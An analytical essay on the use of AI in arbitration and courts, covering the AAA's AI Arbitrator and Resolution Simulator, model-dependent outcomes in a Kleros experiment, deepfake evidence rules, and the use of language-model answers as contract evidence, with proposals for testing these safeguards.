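The published figures concern speed and cost. According to the product page, cases finish 20 to 25 per cent faster and cost 35 to 45 per cent less. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) repeats these percentages but adds that the system had issued no awards as of March 2026, partly because both sides must consent to its use. The percentages therefore probably began as estimates, although the Association now calls them early results.

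In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the Association said the tool could cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, a reduction of 40 to 50 per cent and about twice the one on the product page. The rules allow ten business days each for the answer to the claim and the three main submissions, or eight weeks in all. The parties must then comment on the summary and the arbitrator must finish the award, so a case can end within 45 days only if the parties file early.

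None of these figures shows whether the awards are right. The American Arbitration Association's video on guardrails and oversight for its *AI Arbitrator* describes evaluations of the system's reliability and possible bias, but the product page gives no accuracy rate from them.

The release notes give more specific evidence. They list faults that the July update fixed, including that the AI assistant could give the same answer about different documents and that the system could use an unfinished analysis for the award. The remaining faults included that the case page could wrongly indicate that a claimant had filed no position statement, and that an issue analysis could fail to appear. The Association asks affected users to contact it so that it can confirm that the arbitrator has everything. Publishing the list is useful, but it does not give a failure rate because it omits the number of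 cases affected.

An accuracy test would also have to define a correct award. The system learned from the Association's past construction awards, according to Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*. If the test counts an award as correct when it matches past arbitrators' decisions, the system will score well for repeating their mistakes. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns that a model trained on such awards could reproduce a tendency to favour certain contract clauses or industry practices. Gorer also warns that the training data may be incomplete or selective because awards are often confidential.

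### What the human reviewer adds

The Association's main assurance is that a trained person reviews every draft. Gorer points to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong, and worries that arbitrators could gradually shift from deciding cases to approving drafts. According to Mondaq, the Association had published no firm guidance on how closely the arbitrator must review the submissions and the award.

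Suppose that 10 of every 100 drafts reach the wrong result. A reviewer who signs everything leaves all ten errors. A reviewer who corrects five of them but spoils one good draft leaves six. A reviewer who corrects only two and spoils three leaves eleven, which is worse than no review. The last two reviewers change almost the same number of drafts, six and five, so counting changes can't show which of them reduces errors.

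The Association could measure this with closed cases by giving some arbitrators only the files and others the files plus an AI draft, with errors planted in some of the drafts. If arbitrators with flawed drafts accepted errors that the others avoided, the drafts would be causing harm that an arbitrator's signature does not prevent. The test should also include errors in the summaries, because an arbitrator who relies on a summary may never open the document it misdescribes.

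### Rehearsing before the same judge

The American Arbitration Association (2026) announced its Resolution Simulator in March, stating that the tool uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator. One party describes a construction dispute and receives a non-binding simulated decision. According to the association's *Resolution Simulator* page, that party supplies the arguments for both sides and can adjust the key issues the AI identifies.

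The tool could help parties settle because many disputes continue only while both sides expect to win. Suppose a builder claims $100,000 and each side would spend another $10,000 on the arbitration. If the builder thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, it will accept no less than $60,000. If the owner thinks the builder's chance is only 30 per cent, the owner will pay no more than $40,000, so they cannot agree. If both use the simulations and conclude that the chance is 50 per cent, any payment between $40,000 and $60,000 leaves both better off than continuing.

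This works only if the simulations bring the two sides' expectations closer together. Each side writes the other's case itself, and will probably write it less well than the opponent would. If the builder's estimate falls only to 65 per cent and the owner's rises only to 35 per cent, the builder still wants at least $55,000 and the owner will still pay at most $45,000.

A party could also use the simulator to tune its submission to the AI Arbitrator, by running several versions of its argument against the same description of the other side's case and filing the one that does best. This is an inference from the two tools' shared reasoning, and none of the Association's accounts reports a test of it. But the Association suggests using the simulator to develop legal strategy, and earlier experiments found that many model judges' decisions are affected by who argues a case and how. Rehearsing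 could improve the decision if it leads the builder to find the missing email, but it makes the decision less reliable if it only shows the builder which phrasing is more likely to win.

Rehearsal gives a limited advantage because, in the real case, the opponent writes its own reply and a human arbitrator can reject the draft. The Association could also count how often a party runs the same dispute. To test for tuning directly, it could have lawyers prepare submissions for old cases with and without the simulator, then compare the AI's verdicts with those of arbitrators who never saw its analysis. If access to the simulator improved results with the AI but not with the arbitrators, the lawyers would have learned to tune their submissions to the model.

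### Ninety-nine disputes and three models

A party that can choose the model that decides has less need to tune its submission. *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's arbitration blog, reports an experiment with real customer disputes from Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. The disputes were over issues such as unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges. Lemon sends some of these claims to Kleros, an online service that randomly draws a panel of jurors from a crowd of volunteers.

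ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also decided 99 of the cases, with the same instructions and decision rules as the human jurors. ChatGPT ruled for the customer in 3 cases and Claude in 14. The post does not report how often the two models agreed, but these totals mean they disagreed on between 11 and 17 cases, depending on how many of ChatGPT's three rulings for the customer Claude shared.

Claude's total was closer to the human jurors' total, but this does not show that it agreed with them on individual cases, because two judges can each find for 14 customers without choosing the same ones. The post does not report a rate of agreement with the jurors, whose verdicts could also be wrong. The experiment therefore measures how much the result depends on the model, but not which model is right.

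The same 99 cases then went to a newer version, Claude Opus 4.8. The table reconstructs the comparison from the published counts.

| | Opus 4.8 for the customer | Opus 4.8 for Lemon |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 for the customer | 4 | 10 |
| Opus 4.7 for Lemon | 1 | 84 |

The versions agreed on 88 cases, or 89 per cent. Much of this agreement could have arisen by chance, because both versions decided most cases in Lemon's favour. Two unrelated judges who favoured Lemon as often as these versions did would agree on about 81 cases. The change was large for customers, since 10 of the 14 who won under the older version lost under the newer one.

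If the 11 changes came from random variation between runs, each should have been about equally likely to go either way, and a split as uneven as ten to one would occur only about 1 per cent of the time. The update therefore seems to have changed the standard that the model applied.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they applied the burden of proof differently. In one case, a customer disputed a payment of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no authentication record linking the customer to the payment. The older version treated this as strong initial evidence of fraud. The newer version accepted that Lemon's defence was weak but held that the customer still had to prove the claim.

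That rule is consistent but may be less accurate. In Shin's theory of arbitration, a missing record counts against the party that was likely to have it. Lemon presumably controls the authentication logs, while a customer can hardly prove they never made a payment. A system designer can correct this by telling the model who bears the burden of proof on each kind of question, instead of leaving this to each new version.

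A Wolters Kluwer post compares choosing a model to choosing an arbitrator, which parties already put a lot of effort into. A company that knows which version favours it has an incentive to name that version in its contracts. If the developer later withdraws that version, the contract no longer settles which model to use, and a clause that allows any successor could change the odds as much as this update did. The post suggests lists of approved models, disclosure of the model and version used in each case, and a right to object to a model with a known leaning.

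The post mainly suggests using a panel of several models, perhaps dozens. But voting averages out the models' leanings only if they differ. Based on the published totals, a majority vote of the three models tested would have found for between 4 and 7 customers. The jurors found for at least 9, since their total was closer to 14 than to 3, so the panel would have found for fewer customers than the jurors did. All three authors hold positions at Kleros, which sells decisions by large panels. This doesn't undermine the counts, but it is a reason to want an independent test of the remedy.

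### Fabricated evidence in court

A court usually has more ways to check evidence than an online panel, but it lacks the resources to use them on everything. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, the plaintiffs filed a video that purported to show a witness testifying. The judge became suspicious because the witness spoke in a monotone, her face showed little emotion and her expressions repeated. The court concluded that the video was a deepfake and dismissed the case in September 2025. It also doubted other exhibits but lacked the time, money and technical expertise to determine whether they were authentic.

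The court caught this fake by watching it, which works only on poor forgeries. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, people identified pictures from the best generator as synthetic less than half the time. A forged message log or receipt may contain nothing that looks odd to a judge. Dismissing the whole case is a heavy penalty that may deter other litigants, but only in proportion to their chance of being caught.

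Courts also face parties who seek the liar's dividend by calling genuine evidence fake. In the Canadian case *R. v. Flett*, a deepfake defence of this kind failed. Raising the possibility of a deepfake is therefore not always enough, but one case does not show how often such claims succeed.

Challenges to evidence as a possible deepfake still seem rare. In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, 15 of 931 judges (1.6 per cent) had handled one. The survey does not show how many of the challenged items were fake. It also cannot show how many forgeries reach court, because nobody challenges a fake they do not suspect.

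In the United States, the disagreement is mainly about whether such low numbers justify new rules. Under the existing federal rule on authentication, a party only has to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party claims. The federal courts' advisory committee on evidence rules has drafted a stricter test for suspected deepfakes. The challenger would first have to produce enough evidence for a jury to find that AI had fabricated the item. The party offering it would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely genuine than not.

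The difference would matter for a recording that a judge thinks has a 40 per cent chance of being genuine. Under the existing rule, the judge could let the jury hear it if a reasonable juror might believe it is genuine, whereas a properly supported challenge would keep it out under the draft. Supporters argue that jurors cannot easily forget a convincing fake, and that changing a federal rule takes years, so waiting for a wave of forgeries would leave courts unprepared. Opponents reply that judges have dealt with forged documents and altered photographs under the existing rules, that few deepfakes have appeared, and that a special procedure could encourage lawyers to challenge genuine recordings.

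The committee chose in 2025 to keep this draft in reserve. A separate proposal, Rule 707, was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. It covers machine analysis that a party offers without calling an expert, such as a program's estimate of how an accident happened. The analysis would have to meet the standard for expert testimony, which requires sufficient data and a reliable method reliably applied. Supporters want to stop parties from avoiding that standard by leaving the expert out. Critics argue that courts can already apply it, and that a special rule might encourage parties to offer machine output without a witness who can be questioned about it. Rule 707 would do little about forged photographs, because forgers present them as records of events, not as machine analysis.

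### When a model's answer is the evidence

Parties may also ask a court to treat a language model's answer as evidence. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) argue for this when a contract does not address the point in dispute. They took real contracts, hid a negotiated term in each, and asked readers to predict it from the rest. Because they knew the hidden term, they could measure accuracy directly.

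Lay readers recovered the term about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Experienced lawyers did so 59 per cent of the time and language models 88 per cent. Arbel and Hoffman also changed terms elsewhere in the contracts and found that the models' predictions changed accordingly, so the models were not relying only on what such contracts usually provide. They estimate that general expectations about deals account for about two thirds of the models' success and the specific wording for one third.

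This experiment is much better evidence of reliability than a description of safeguards, but litigation may be harder. The models were nearly always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60 per cent of the time when it was unusual, which was still better than every human group. If "nearly always" means 98 per cent and three quarters of litigated contracts contain unusual terms, overall accuracy would be about 70 per cent. The experiment also used terms that the parties had agreed. In a real gap, the parties may never have considered the question, or may have left it open because they disagreed, so there would be no agreed term to recover.

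Under Arbel and Hoffman's approach, the parties can consult a model about what a contract means, but the judge still decides. In their example, a manufacturer made glass bottles based on a buyer's sales forecast, and the contract does not say whether the forecast binds the buyer. The manufacturer's lawyers give the contract to a model, which assigns an 87 per cent probability that the forecast is binding and 11 per cent that it is not. They disclose the model, its version, the prompt, the system instructions and the settings. They must also disclose what tools the model could use, because a model with internet access might find material about the dispute itself. The buyer can then run a competing query, and the judge decides how much weight to give each result.

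These disclosures let the buyer repeat the manufacturer's query, but they do not show how many other queries the manufacturer tried. If 20 prompts gave probabilities between 45 and 87 per cent and the lawyers disclosed only the one that gave 87, the disclosure could be entirely accurate but would still mislead. The buyer can search for a prompt that favours its own reading, but then the judge sees two selected extremes, and the side that ran more queries may have the more extreme one.

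Arbel and Hoffman suggest that judges could require *sensitivity analyses*, which show how much the answer changes when the prompt or model does, or appoint a neutral expert to run a separate query. Either would help counter selective prompting. A stricter rule would require both sides to agree on the prompts and models before anyone sees an answer, or to hand over a log of every run.

They also call for severe and visible sanctions for fabricated outputs, a term they use to include underhanded ways of steering a model. Inventing an output is easier to punish than steering a model toward one. If the buyer repeats the manufacturer's query and gets a different answer, the first answer may be a forgery or simply a rare result of random variation. Unlike a screenshot, a log stored by the model's provider could settle which it was.

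The parties could instead name the model in the contract before any dispute, in what Arbel and Hoffman call a *Choice of Model* clause. This prevents each side from shopping for a favourable model later, though a stronger party could still insist on one that suits it at the start. A clause can also name a panel of models. In a test on 119 contracts, a panel that required a strict majority gave no answer on eight, so the clause needs a rule for that case. The models' errors were also strongly correlated, so Arbel and Hoffman regard agreement among models as replication of a result rather than independent confirmation.

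### Which safeguard catches which failure

The table sorts the main safeguards by the failures they address.

| Safeguard | Can catch | Usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Obvious errors in a summary or draft | Errors the reviewer accepts because the draft is plausible |
| Disclosure of model and prompts | A hidden choice of model or a loaded question | Discarded queries, and errors that all the models share |
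| Original files | Later edits and mismatched dates or devices | A staged scene, or a real photograph with a false story |
| Live questioning | An invented witness, or a story that collapses under follow-up questions | A skilled liar, or a fact that no witness knows |
| Appeal | A legal error visible in the reasons | A false fact that the first judge believed |

Original files and live questioning matter most against fabrication, because they give the court information that the forger did not choose to file. A judge who has only a compressed copy of a video cannot examine the device's records or see what came before and after the clip. In a case like *Mendones*, a court can also require the supposed witness to appear and answer questions. Appearing by video link gives weaker protection if the witness could be synthetic too, so someone would need to confirm the person's identity separately.

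The AI Arbitrator takes only cases that need no hearing, so its procedure excludes live questioning. This matters little in a dispute over the meaning of a contract whose text both sides accept, but it matters more when the builder in the earlier example offers an email that the owner denies sending. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitration Explained* describes cases that need witness testimony as unsuitable for the system, but parties may not discover that they need a witness until they see the other side's documents. The rules let the Association remove a case that does not fit the process, and a credible challenge to a document's authenticity would be a sensible reason to do so.

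Appeals give parties in arbitration little protection if a draft award is wrong. US courts can set an award aside if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, committed misconduct or was biased, but they generally cannot review the reasoning, law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government. He doubts that even an invented citation would be enough on its own to overturn an award.

In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a party asked a federal court in California to overturn an arbitration award, partly on the allegation that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide the case. The court dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, so it did not decide how much of the job an arbitrator may delegate. In January 2026, the California Senate approved a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. Enforcing the ban would require proof of how an arbitrator had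 used the software in private, which would be much easier to establish with a record of the AI's draft and the arbitrator's changes. The parties in an AI Arbitrator case do not see the draft, even after the award.

Few people will appeal over a £30 vase, and a platform will not hold a hearing for every such dispute. But it could draw a few hundred closed disputes at random each year and pay trained people to review them. The reviewers would contact both sides, examine the original files and decide each case without seeing the automated verdict. If they reached a different result in 40 of 400 cases, the platform would know that its system and careful human review disagreed about 10 per cent of the time, give or take 3 points. It could also count how many of the 40 had gone against the buyer. Repeating the review after each model update would reveal a shift like the one between the two versions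 of Claude before it affected thousands of customers.
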